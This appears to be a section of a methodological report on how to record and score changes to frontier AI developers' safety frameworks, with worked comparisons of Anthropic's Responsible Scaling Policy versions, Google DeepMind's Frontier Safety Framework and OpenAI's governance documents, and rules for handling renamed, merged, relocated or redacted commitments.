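A useful list gives the date, the old wording, the new wording and the location of each passage. It should also show whether the company added, removed, reworded or moved the provision. The compiler's opinion of whether the change weakens the framework belongs in a separate column, so that readers who disagree with it can still use the facts.

Listing changes provision by provision is manageable. Stelling and colleagues read a little over 100 pages for all twelve companies, or about nine pages per framework. One person can compare two versions of a document that size in a day or so.

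METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how such a comparison might look. METR wrote it as a model document for an imaginary developer and set its August and November 2025 versions side by side. A few of the differences are:

| August 2025 | November 2025 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment "may inform decisions" | Outside evaluators get access to the most capable versions of a model, with an exception for models similar to safe ones | Reworded in the summary |
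| Examples of risks to society include economic security and concentration of power | The corresponding passage has no such examples | Removed from this passage |
| "Independent external assessors" | "Independent external evaluators" | Renamed |
| No such section in the contents | A section on risk reports for internal use | Added |
| No such section in the contents | A changelog | Added |

In the first row, the August sentence is about whether outsiders influence decisions and the November sentence is about what they can test, so it would be wrong to list this as a change from "may" to a firm promise. Both passages also come from summaries, so a compiler would have to read the full sections before concluding that the commitment had changed.

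METR also marks whether each passage in the November version derives from the EU's code of practice, from California's law or from neither. The same labels would be valuable in a list of changes to a real company's framework, because if a company deletes a promise that no law requires, outsiders can't rely on a regulator to restore it.

Some developers publish changelogs. Anthropic's policy includes one that lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Thirteen months passed between the first two, but after version 3.0 in February 2026 the company issued four more in 134 days. A researcher who scores frameworks once a year would miss most of these, but can at least use the changelog's dates to report which version a score refers to and how many have followed.

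A company's description of its own changes is weaker evidence than the old and new texts of the policy. In October 2024, Anthropic announced as improvements a set of changes that SaferAI judged to be a step backwards. Outsiders make mistakes too. The forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* examined the same update, and some replies disputed its reading. One explained that an apparent change in danger thresholds was only a change in terminology. Another pointed out that the post recommended an assessment every six months although the policy already promised one. Readers could settle the second point by checking the policy, but it is harder to settle whether a framework deserves 34% or 37%.

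### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53 gives compilers some help. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If it makes a material modification, it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders need both changelogs and justifications to distinguish sensible adaptation from weaker commitments. The modification rule requires a justification, but it doesn't require the company to list its changes or keep the old version online. A company could publish a rewritten framework with a paragraph about new evidence and leave readers to find the deleted promises themselves. The company also decides which changes are material, and it might not count replacing "will"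 with "may" in one sentence.

Researchers can fill most of this gap by saving every version when it appears. They could then list the changes beside the company's justification for them. If the company discusses new testing methods but doesn't explain why it dropped a promise about outside audits, the list will show that omission.

### Frequent breaks and convenient ones

The OECD's *Data and Metadata Presentation and Reporting Handbook* (2005), a draft guide for statistical agencies, acknowledges that breaks often make statistics less useful. Ten waves of scoring allow nine comparisons between consecutive waves. A new codebook in every wave rules out all nine. Two breaks leave seven possible, but they still prevent anyone from comparing the first wave with the tenth.

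Scorers can avoid frequent breaks by revising their codebooks rarely. Frequent rewrites by companies don't require breaks, since a scorer can apply one codebook to all nine versions of Anthropic's policy. Transparency International made one large change in 2012 and kept the same reference values afterwards, and SaferAI says it has kept its method fixed since changing it. Researchers who still have the old texts can also remove a break later by re-scoring them with the new codebook.

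More worryingly, a scorer could use a break to hide an unwelcome trend. For example, an organization that has advised several companies on their frameworks might find that the companies' scores are falling. It could then declare a break and start again, and its reasons for updating the codebook might all be true.

Scorers can make it much harder to hide a decline behind a break by announcing a revision before they read the new frameworks and by scoring at least some of the new texts under the old codebook too. In the invented example, readers would see the decline at once from the score of 34. Readers should be suspicious if a scorer still has its old codebook and coders but refuses to produce this overlap. SaferAI's July 2025 break doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything, since SaferAI gave sensible reasons for narrowing its evidence and its new ratings included lower scores for two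 leading companies. But scoring even those two under the old method as well would have shown whether the change in method caused the drop.

### Deciding whether the whole became weaker

A list of changes doesn't provide an overall judgment of a policy. People who agreed on what had changed in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy still disagreed on what the changes meant. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the new text, concludes that almost no meaningful commitments remain on decisions to release models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defense written in a personal capacity, accepts that the policy has moved away from hard commitments, but replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors didn't make similar promises. A list of changes can't settle how much a firm promise is worth when the company that made it can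 withdraw it.

A list of changes can still support an overall verdict in some cases. If a company weakens several provisions and strengthens none, its total score drops under any codebook that gives those provisions positive weight and scores weaker wording lower, so readers don't need to agree on the weights.

When some provisions get stronger and others weaker, the compiler can calculate which weights would reverse the verdict. Suppose a company's score on pausing falls from 75% to 25%, while its score on harmful manipulation rises from 25% to 50%. The total falls if the pause item has more than half the weight of the manipulation item. Anyone who considers pausing at least as important as manipulation should therefore conclude that the framework became weaker, while someone who considers manipulation three times as important should conclude that it became stronger. With thirty changes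 in both directions, there is no simple threshold like this, and readers who want a verdict will again need a codebook to weight the changes.

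## When a renamed or restructured commitment counts as the same commitment

Anyone who lists the changes in a framework has to decide which new passage replaced which old one. That is easy when a company edits a few sentences but hard when it reorganizes the whole document, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) links to marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 on its version list, but not for version 3.0, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, so readers had to match the old and new commitments themselves.

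The other approaches depend on the same judgment. With a fixed codebook, coders must decide whether a new passage still fits an old item. When they re-score, they must decide which old passages count toward a new item. An anchor item can link two waves only if coders match it to the same commitment in both.

Mistakes in matching renamed commitments to their earlier versions can change a score substantially. Suppose a framework has 40 equally weighted provisions, each scoring 50%, and the company renames four without changing what they require. If coders score those four as missing, the overall score falls by 4 × 50 ÷ 40 = 5 percentage points.

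### Five possible outcomes

A correspondence table accounts for every provision in both texts and gives each one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Kept | One old provision has one successor |
| Split | One old provision has several successors |
| Merged | Several old provisions share one successor |
| Dropped | An old provision has no successor |
| New | A new provision has no predecessor |

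A company can keep a provision and still weaken it. xAI did this several times by replacing "would" with "may". The table therefore needs a separate column for whether each surviving provision became firmer, weaker or neither. Without it, compilers may record a badly weakened provision as dropped, and readers won't be able to tell weakened provisions from missing ones.

A company can combine two thresholds and keep only the higher one, so the compiler should check what happened to each old provision before recording a merge.

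### A test for whether a commitment survived

Coders can describe any commitment by its trigger, the action it requires, the person responsible, the discretion it leaves and its exceptions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) provides a good example. The company organized that policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. One clause covers a model that turns out, during training, to be as capable as a model that needs the third level of security:

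| Element | What the clause contains |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model in training is at least as capable as one that requires ASL-3 security |
| Required action | Pause training until that security is in place and sufficient |
| Responsible person | "We", with nobody named in the clause |
| Discretion | "Will pause", though the company measures the model's capabilities itself |
| Exceptions | A footnote two pages later lets the company lower its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones |

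A commitment's name isn't one of the five elements, so a new name alone changes nothing. A new provision counts as the successor of an old one if, in some realistic situation, both would require the same kind of action from the company. The coder then compares the five elements to see whether the commitment became firmer or weaker. If no such situation exists, the coder records the old provision as dropped and the other as new.

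Anthropic renamed one of its thresholds without changing the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the threshold "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" and applies it to AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) calls it "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", with the same definition, company plan and recommendation to other developers. The right entry is "kept, no change", although a coder who searched for the old heading would find nothing.

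Coders applying the test must still judge which situations are realistic and which actions are of the same kind. Two coders should therefore match the provisions separately and publish their disagreements. If they disagree on six of 40 equally weighted provisions, and each disagreement changes a provision's score by 25 points, the total could differ by up to 6 × 25 ÷ 40, or about 3.8 points. They should therefore publish the lowest and highest totals along with their preferred one.

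### Google DeepMind's edits

Google DeepMind's sentence on updating safety cases is easy to match between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, which came out in February and September 2025 according to *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The only change is that the company gave itself discretion, replacing "will" with "may", so the commitment is the same but weaker. In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), the company still promises a review of the safety case before deployment and makes only later updates optional.

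The thresholds are more contentious. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had "sharpened" their definitions in version 3.0, while Stelling and colleagues thought that the company had made them vaguer. A general label like either of these is hard to check, but readers can check a change in one element. Three kinds of edit come up often:

- **Removing a number.** Suppose a threshold applies when AI doubles the speed of research ("2x"), and the next version refers only to a substantial acceleration. The threshold has survived, but the company now has more discretion over when it applies.
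- **Merging thresholds.** Suppose a company has one threshold for AI that carries out cyberattacks alone and another for AI that helps human attackers, and it combines them into a threshold for severe harm from cyberattacks. The compiler should take a situation that met each old threshold and ask whether it would meet the new one. If an automated attack on a small company no longer counts, part of the old commitment has gone.
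- **Removing a name.** Suppose a named safety council had to approve a release, and the next version gives the decision to an "appropriate governance function". Someone must still approve the release, but outsiders no longer know whom to ask, and the company can change who decides without editing its framework.

Google DeepMind revised its framework again in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has changes in both directions:

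| Subject | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to assess a later version of a model | It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | The same, and the company believes the gain could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable | Weaker |
| Assessment before a first external release | No exception in the main commitment | An exception for low-risk releases if "the appropriate governance function" accepts the risk | Weaker |
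| Conditions for accepting the risk of a dangerous model | Introduced by "for example" | "For example" removed | Firmer |
| Misalignment | Illustrative thresholds with no conditions for accepting the risk | A threshold with such conditions | Firmer |

The change in the first row is easy to miss. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind said it would assess a more capable version of a model because its earlier safety case might no longer hold. In version 3.1, it made that reason a second condition for the assessment. If a model improves a lot but the company thinks its safety case still holds, it no longer has to carry out the full assessment.

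The change in the third row makes less difference than it seems to. Google DeepMind removed "for example", which had allowed it to accept a risk on other grounds. But one of the remaining conditions still lets the company proceed if it "otherwise" judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to similar models.

The misalignment row also shows why coders shouldn't search by heading. The summary of version 2.0 in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, refers to "deceptive alignment" (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, 2025). Google DeepMind called the subject "misalignment" in version 3.0 and combined it with AI research in version 3.1. A coder looking for a separate misalignment section in the latest text would record a deletion, even though the company had added a condition.

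An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the company raised its security standard for misuse risks to include measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. Version 3.1 is therefore probably firmer than 3.0 on security and misalignment, but weaker on when the company must assess a model.

### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0 needs a longer table. These are some of the main provisions:

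| Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Levels for present and future models | ASL-3 protections as a company commitment, and stronger ones as recommendations to the industry | Split | Weaker for future models |
| Restrict deployment and training if safeguards fall short | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Kept | Weaker |
| Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports | Risk Reports | Merged | Mixed |
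| Threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work | None | Dropped | |
| Threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress | Nearly the same threshold, under a new name | Kept | Little change in the trigger |
| Notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2 protection | None | Dropped from this document | |
| Annual outside review of procedural compliance | The same | Kept | No change |
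| None | Frontier Safety Roadmap | New | Public goals, not binding |
| None | External review of some Risk Reports | New | Binding in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic still uses the term ASL, but only for protections on existing models. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. GovAI stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. But the earlier policy also required at least ASL-4 security for future models that reached the higher AI research threshold, and expected it for those that reached the more serious weapons threshold. Version 3.0 includes security of roughly that strength only in its recommendations to the industry. A coder who tracked commitments by their ASL labels would therefore record ASL-3 as continued and ASL-4 as deleted.

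Anthropic's old policy had two AI research thresholds, and the new policy keeps the higher one and drops the lower rather than merging them. The new policy's single threshold is two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, achieved in one year, which is how Anthropic had already defined the higher threshold. Dropping the lower threshold also removed a promise to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing their own aims. GovAI notes that some of this analysis may still appear in Risk Reports.

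The reports need the closest reading. Under version 2.2, after fully assessing a model, Anthropic had to compile a Capability Report and show that the model was far enough below the dangerous thresholds. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. It then had to show in a Safeguards Report that those safeguards were good enough, or restrict deployment and further scaling.

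Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some that it uses only internally. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic still has a duty to report, and that duty is in some ways broader and firmer than under the earlier policy, which required only published summaries when the company released a model. But the duty to act on a report is much weaker, because an unfavorable finding no longer triggers a specific action.

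Some duties moved within the document. In version 2.2, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, had to notify the board promptly of violations that posed a material risk. In version 3.0, that duty is no longer on the officer's list but appears under noncompliance reporting, where "we" will notify the board. The trigger and action are nearly the same, but it is less clear who is responsible, so a compiler should record the provision as kept, with one element weakened.

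Other duties, such as running exercises for incidents that might require a pause in training, have no successor in the new policy. Anthropic deals with legal requirements in a separate compliance framework, so it is safer to describe these duties as "dropped from this document" than as "abandoned".

### The revisions from 3.1 to 3.4

A commitment can also change while its name stays the same, as in Anthropic's smaller updates. The threshold called "Novel chemical/biological weapons production" originally covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. By version 3.4, a model had to be able to substitute for scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. This capability requirement sounds harder to meet, but the harm requirement is lower. The harm involved used to be "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such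 as COVID-19, and now it need only be comparable. A coder therefore can't say which version is stricter without considering particular models.

The threshold for automated research changed too. Anthropic had estimated the normal pace of progress at about 35 times a year by multiplying yearly gains of 4.2 times in computing power, 2.8 times in algorithms and 3 times in improvements after training. Two years of progress in one year would be 35², or about 1,200, which the company rounded to 1,000. In version 3.4, Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate of progress with a rise from 9 to 81.

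The older threshold figure of 1,000 and the newer one of 81 are not directly comparable, because the newer illustration leaves out improvements after training. Without them, the older figure would be (4.2 × 2.8)², or about 138. Anthropic also no longer uses 2018–2024 as a fixed baseline. It now compares progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

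The more important change concerns AI that only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its earlier rate, and AI tools doubled it back to where it was. Anthropic says this would not cross the threshold, because overall progress hasn't accelerated. But it would also treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace its entire research staff at up to about five times the cost.

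This definition also determines which models are "highly capable", a term that controls when Anthropic must delay a model because of its competitors' position and when it must seek outside review. Editing one definition can therefore change several commitments whose wording stays the same. A correspondence table should list the provisions that depend on each defined term.

The pause commitment changed only in tone. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" doing so. It acknowledged that it already had this freedom under version 3.0. The new sentence has no specific trigger and requires only serious thought, so it deserves little credit as a commitment.

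Version 3.2 deserves a higher score. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, when choosing outside reviewers. It now needs the trust's approval, and the trust can request a review itself. Giving another body power over a decision is a firmer commitment under any reasonable codebook.

### Where the old and new pause commitments differ

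The clearest way to compare the pause commitments is to work out what Anthropic would have to do in particular situations. Each row below assumes that the company has trained, or is about to train, a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The first four concern a model that meets the definition of "highly capable":

| Situation | Under version 2.2 | Under version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Restrict deployment and training | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
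| All competitors with such models have strong safeguards | Restrict | Delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good |
| Competitors' progress or safeguards are unclear | Restrict | No duty to delay |
| A competitor goes ahead with weak safeguards and creates a serious risk | May lower its safeguards, if it admits the danger and presses the US government to act | No duty to delay, but must explain its decision in a Risk Report |
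| The model could help a well-supported team make a novel biological weapon but is not "highly capable" | Define the required safeguards before training or deployment, with ASL-4 expected | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, with no duty to delay |

The left-hand entries are based on reading the duty to restrict as covering future safety levels. Anthropic stated this duty explicitly only for ASL-3, but the policy's introduction describes a general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic could also use interim measures that gave the same assurance, and it expected to need stronger restrictions only rarely.

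The two policies require similar things in the first two situations. They differ most when Anthropic doesn't know enough about its competitors, which may well be the usual case, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic still had a duty to restrict under version 2.2 when it was uncertain, but under version 3.0 it needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before it has any duty to delay. GovAI describes this as a change of baseline. The company used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if others did less, and now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if others do more or if it has a clear lead.

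### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics and defenders of version 3.0 disagree about what the old text required and about whether Anthropic should have bound itself that way. The second disagreement doesn't affect a commitment-strength score, which depends only on the text and can be high even if the promise was a bad idea.

Anthropic writes in the introduction to version 3.0 that its previous policy committed it to reducing risks "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overstates the commitment, because that policy already included the footnote on competitors. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, describes the old commitments more weakly in a passage that GovAI quotes, calling the change a move away from "implied unilateral commitments". GovAI thinks the footnote made all the old commitments conditional in principle, but it also faults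 Anthropic for failing to correct people who believed the pause commitment was binding.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He quotes an exchange in which a critic said the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, rebuked the critic, saying the conditions were "very clear", and pointed to a sentence committing the company to pause if its safety procedures fell behind. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them in advance.

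Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different versions of the policy. Hubinger cited a sentence from the original 2023 version. GovAI reports that the original allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, Anthropic widened this to cover any competitor that reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk. People who remember a nearly unconditional promise are fairly accurate about the 2023 text, but the broad exception that others point to is in version 2.2. A series of scores that starts in 2023 should therefore show some weakening in October 2024 as well as in February 2026.

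Whether the commitment should have been binding is a separate question. Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change. First, tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which leaves the company with only a weak public case for asking others to act. Second, governments have moved slowly and now put more weight on competitiveness. Third, the company may be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, since the research organization RAND says the highest security level in RAND's framework is "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's intent.

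According to GovAI, Anthropic also argues that a company has a reason not to admit that a model is dangerous if doing so could force it to stop. An honest Risk Report might then be worth more than a pause commitment that pushes the company towards reassuring conclusions. But GovAI points out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They never expected Anthropic to pause, and they would rather it say so openly than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They worry most that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

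Mowshowitz agrees that it was better to announce the change than to break the commitment quietly later. He argues Anthropic should still lose trust for abandoning the promise, even if doing so was correct. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" but insists the company made a real promise and should answer for breaking it. The AI Safety Index reviewers, by contrast, treat the weakening of pause pledges as damage to safety frameworks across the industry, and the Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse it.

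Habryka's position shows why scorers should keep the two arguments separate. He would presumably score the old text high for commitment strength and the new one low, while agreeing that Anthropic was right to abandon the old one. A scorer who raised the new text's score because its policy seemed more sensible would no longer be measuring commitment strength.

### Three matchings and three trends

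Even people who agree on all the wording can match the pause commitment in different ways. SaferAI gave version 2.2 a score of 50% on its criterion for halting development. The other scores below are illustrative:

| Matching | Old provision | New provision | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Duty to restrict, with a narrow exception | None | 50% | 0% | −50 |
| Nearest successor | Duty to restrict, with a narrow exception | Duty to delay in two situations | 50% | 25% | −25 |
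| Exception as the working rule | Footnote on going ahead when competitors do | Procedure for going ahead because competitors' models pose similar risks | 25% | 50% | +25 |

Strict matching suits readers who care whether Anthropic will stop regardless of what its competitors do. For them, a delay that depends on competitors is a different commitment because it is conditional.

The second matching follows from the test of shared situations because both policies require a delay when Anthropic has a clear lead. It therefore counts as the same commitment, though the newer version has a narrower trigger and allows more discretion.

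The third matching, for people who think Anthropic would always have used its exception, compares the old rules for going ahead with the new ones. Under version 2.2, the company had to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case for regulation. Under version 3.0, if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks from other developers, it must analyze its competitors and the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. The new procedure is more detailed and involves more people, so its score might rise. It is weaker in one respect, because Anthropic must report its advocacy but no longer promises to invest significantly in it.

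If this item has an average weight, each of the three matchings changes SaferAI's total by less than a point. But a separate series on pause commitments shows a collapse, a decline or an improvement, depending on the matching.

### Evidence that could choose between them

The third matching has the weakest support in the text. Anthropic could use the footnote only if a competitor was creating a serious risk without equivalent safeguards, so treating it as the normal rule ignores every other situation. The third matching would be more plausible if internal records from before the rewrite showed that Anthropic's leaders already planned to use the footnote at the next threshold.

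Choosing between the other two is harder. Researchers could give the 2023 text, version 2.2 and version 3.0 to contract lawyers who don't follow AI, describe a dozen situations without naming the company, and ask what the company must do in each. If the lawyers found a duty to delay in ten situations under version 2.2 and in three under version 3.0, the commitment would have survived in a much narrower form. If they found none under version 3.0, because the company can easily deny having "clear evidence" of a lead, the strict matching would be right.

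Statements from the time, such as what employees told outsiders in 2023, are also evidence of how people understood the original policy, but a casual conversation can't add a duty that the text lacks. Explanations written after the rewrite deserve less weight because both the company and its critics had positions to defend by then.

A company's conduct is more limited evidence of what its policy requires. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out the relevant danger, which suggests that it treated that part of the policy as a real requirement. The activation doesn't show that the company would have accepted a long pause. A future voluntary pause also wouldn't show that version 3.0 required one, since Anthropic can still pause whenever it likes.

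Until someone collects better evidence, scorers should use the nearest successor by default, because they can apply that rule to every company. They should publish the strict result beside the default one. A scorer who counts Anthropic's conditional delay as a successor must also accept a conditional delay from OpenAI or Meta, even if that makes a company look better than the scorer expected.

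## How to score provisions moved to separate or unpublished documents

A provision with no successor in the new framework may still exist somewhere else. There are four possibilities:

| What the company did | Does the commitment still exist? | Who can read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted it | No | Nobody |
| Moved it to another public document | Yes | Everyone |
| Moved it to a document for regulators | Yes | The company and the regulator |
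| Redacted it | Yes | The company, and anyone it shows the full text |

Coders who read only the new framework will score all four much the same. Under the rules that Stelling and colleagues use, a coder can't look for the missing provision in another document or give credit for redacted text. A note that the company has redacted something might earn 10% at most. So a company that tightened its security rules and moved them to a confidential annex would lose about as many points as one that abandoned them.

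In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions, searched companion documents for any that had disappeared, and recorded deletions and moves separately. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Only eight were relocations, and excluding them leaves 222 of 298, still about 75%. Moves to other public documents therefore explain very little of the overall weakening.

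They are easy to miss, though, because for six of the eight, the company's own account of the revision didn't properly identify the change. The eight also include any commitments that companies turned into non-binding recommendations, so even fewer went to a separate document. Zhu could only find moves to public texts, so some "removed" commitments may survive in documents outsiders can't read. The coding also relied on language models, with Zhu as the only human judge.

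### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy.

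The two documents cover different risks. In July 2026, Anthropic said the Responsible Scaling Policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

SaferAI had both the Responsible Scaling Policy and the compliance framework available but scored only version 2.2 of the policy, which Stelling and colleagues considered more comprehensive. That was reasonable for a single wave, and it kept the score comparable with July 2025's. But their main reason for excluding research papers doesn't apply to the compliance framework, which is a standing commitment and presumably the document California would enforce.

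The choice became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2 had called for plans to audit the company's security program. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent checks of its threat modeling, audits of a sample of its controls, and tests by well-known outside experts. Zhu did not find this provision in version 3.0 and at first recorded it as removed, but later changed the entry to "relocated" because the compliance framework describes security controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

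The surviving sentence is much less specific, but it describes a current practice, which Zhu's codebook treats as equivalent to "will". The old text only required plans and described what Anthropic expected them to contain. A coder could reasonably call the new wording weaker in specificity but firmer as a commitment.

Anthropic also may not have moved anything. Zhu quotes the fourth version of the compliance framework, from July 2026. The changelog lists no substantive change to the security section since December 2025. If the changelog is complete, the sentence Zhu quotes already existed two months before Anthropic dropped the audit provision from the Responsible Scaling Policy. Then Anthropic had two overlapping commitments and removed the more detailed one. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic had withdrawn the first three versions from the portal that hosts the framework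 by the time Zhu collected the documents.

### How the choice of documents changes the trend

Imagine a company that publishes a compliance document in December and rewrites its voluntary policy in February. Four equally weighted items score as follows:

| Item | Old policy | New policy | Compliance document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing development | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| Outside audits | 75 | 0 | 50 |
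| Cyberattack risks | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Incident reporting | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Average** | **37.5** | **12.5** | **37.5** |

Researchers who read only the voluntary policy will report a drop from 37.5 to 12.5. If they switch to the compliance document for the second wave, they will report no change. If they read every public document in both waves and use the higher score on each item, the second average is (25 + 50 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 43.75, a gain of about 6 points.

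The result also depends on which dates are compared. In January, the old policy and the compliance document were both in force, and together they scored (50 + 75 + 50 + 50) ÷ 4 = 56.25. Researchers who compared January with March would find a fall of 12.5 points, using the same documents and rules as those who found a gain over the whole period.

Reading all the public documents is the best of these options for measuring what a company has publicly promised, provided researchers do this for every company and every wave. They should still publish the voluntary policy's score separately, because new provisions that a company wrote to satisfy a law could otherwise hide its retreat from promises that went further.

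Using the higher score on each item also assumes that both documents apply to the same models. A company that has made two promises about the same model must keep the stricter one, but a compliance document may cover fewer models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, uses legal thresholds for training compute to determine which models it covers, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not. A coder shouldn't give full credit for a provision that covers only some of the models the old one covered.

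### When to record a move

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, and said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. So OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has two public documents with overlapping subjects. The overlap doesn't show that OpenAI moved any particular commitment from one to the other.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access to its models. Zhu found that only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation survived in version 2, from April 2025. Thirteen months after version 2, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". The delay and the discretionary wording both count against scoring the old promise as moved to that document, so the right entry is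 that OpenAI weakened the commitment in April 2025.

Coders should record a move only if the company says it moved the provision, or if they find a matching passage in a document that was in force when the provision disappeared. They should note which kind of evidence they have. A general reference to other documents isn't enough. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says it will address some regulatory requirements "through separate documents", but doesn't specify where any particular provision went. The earlier promise to notify the US government about more dangerous models should therefore stay coded as "dropped from this document" until someone finds it elsewhere.

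### What companies must publish and what they can withhold

**California.** According to Brookings, SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models with annual revenue above $500 million to post a company-wide safety framework. They can redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53*, they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. These descriptions should help coders distinguish redacted provisions from deleted ones.

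Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu reports that signatories must send each update of their framework within five business days to the EU's AI Office, which supervises their models, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The public may get much less, because the code requires published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and companies can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. METR used similar wording in the August 2025 draft of its model framework, which promised public summaries "as necessary".

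OpenAI, for example, describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the "publicly available summary" of its Safety and Security Framework for the EU. Outsiders can't tell whether the full document contains firmer or more detailed commitments than the summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 let companies redact the frameworks they published, but gave the attorney general access on request to a version with only the redactions federal law required. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, so scorers should check the final text before assuming that the attorney general still has this access.

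The value of a hidden provision depends partly on who holds the full text. In the EU, a regulator already has it, but in California the developer keeps the redacted passages, so an official would have to obtain a passage before enforcing it.

### Four ways to score what nobody can see

Suppose an old framework scored 60 out of 100. Items worth up to 15 points had earned 12 of them, and the company then moved those provisions out of sight. The rest of the text is unchanged and still earns 48 of the remaining 85 points. Scorers could use any of the three rules for an item that has lost its subject, or they could publish bounds:

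| Treatment | New score | Apparent change | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score them as absent | 48 | −12 | The company no longer has these commitments |
| Carry the old score forward | 60 | 0 | The company kept them at the same strength |
| Rescale the visible items | 56.5% | −3.5 | The hidden items are as strong, on average, as the visible ones |
| Publish bounds | 48 to 63 | −12 to +3 | The hidden items could earn anything from 0 to 15 |

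Scoring these provisions as absent lowers the score by 12 points. If the company only moved them, that drop reflects lost visibility, but readers will mistake it for weaker commitments.

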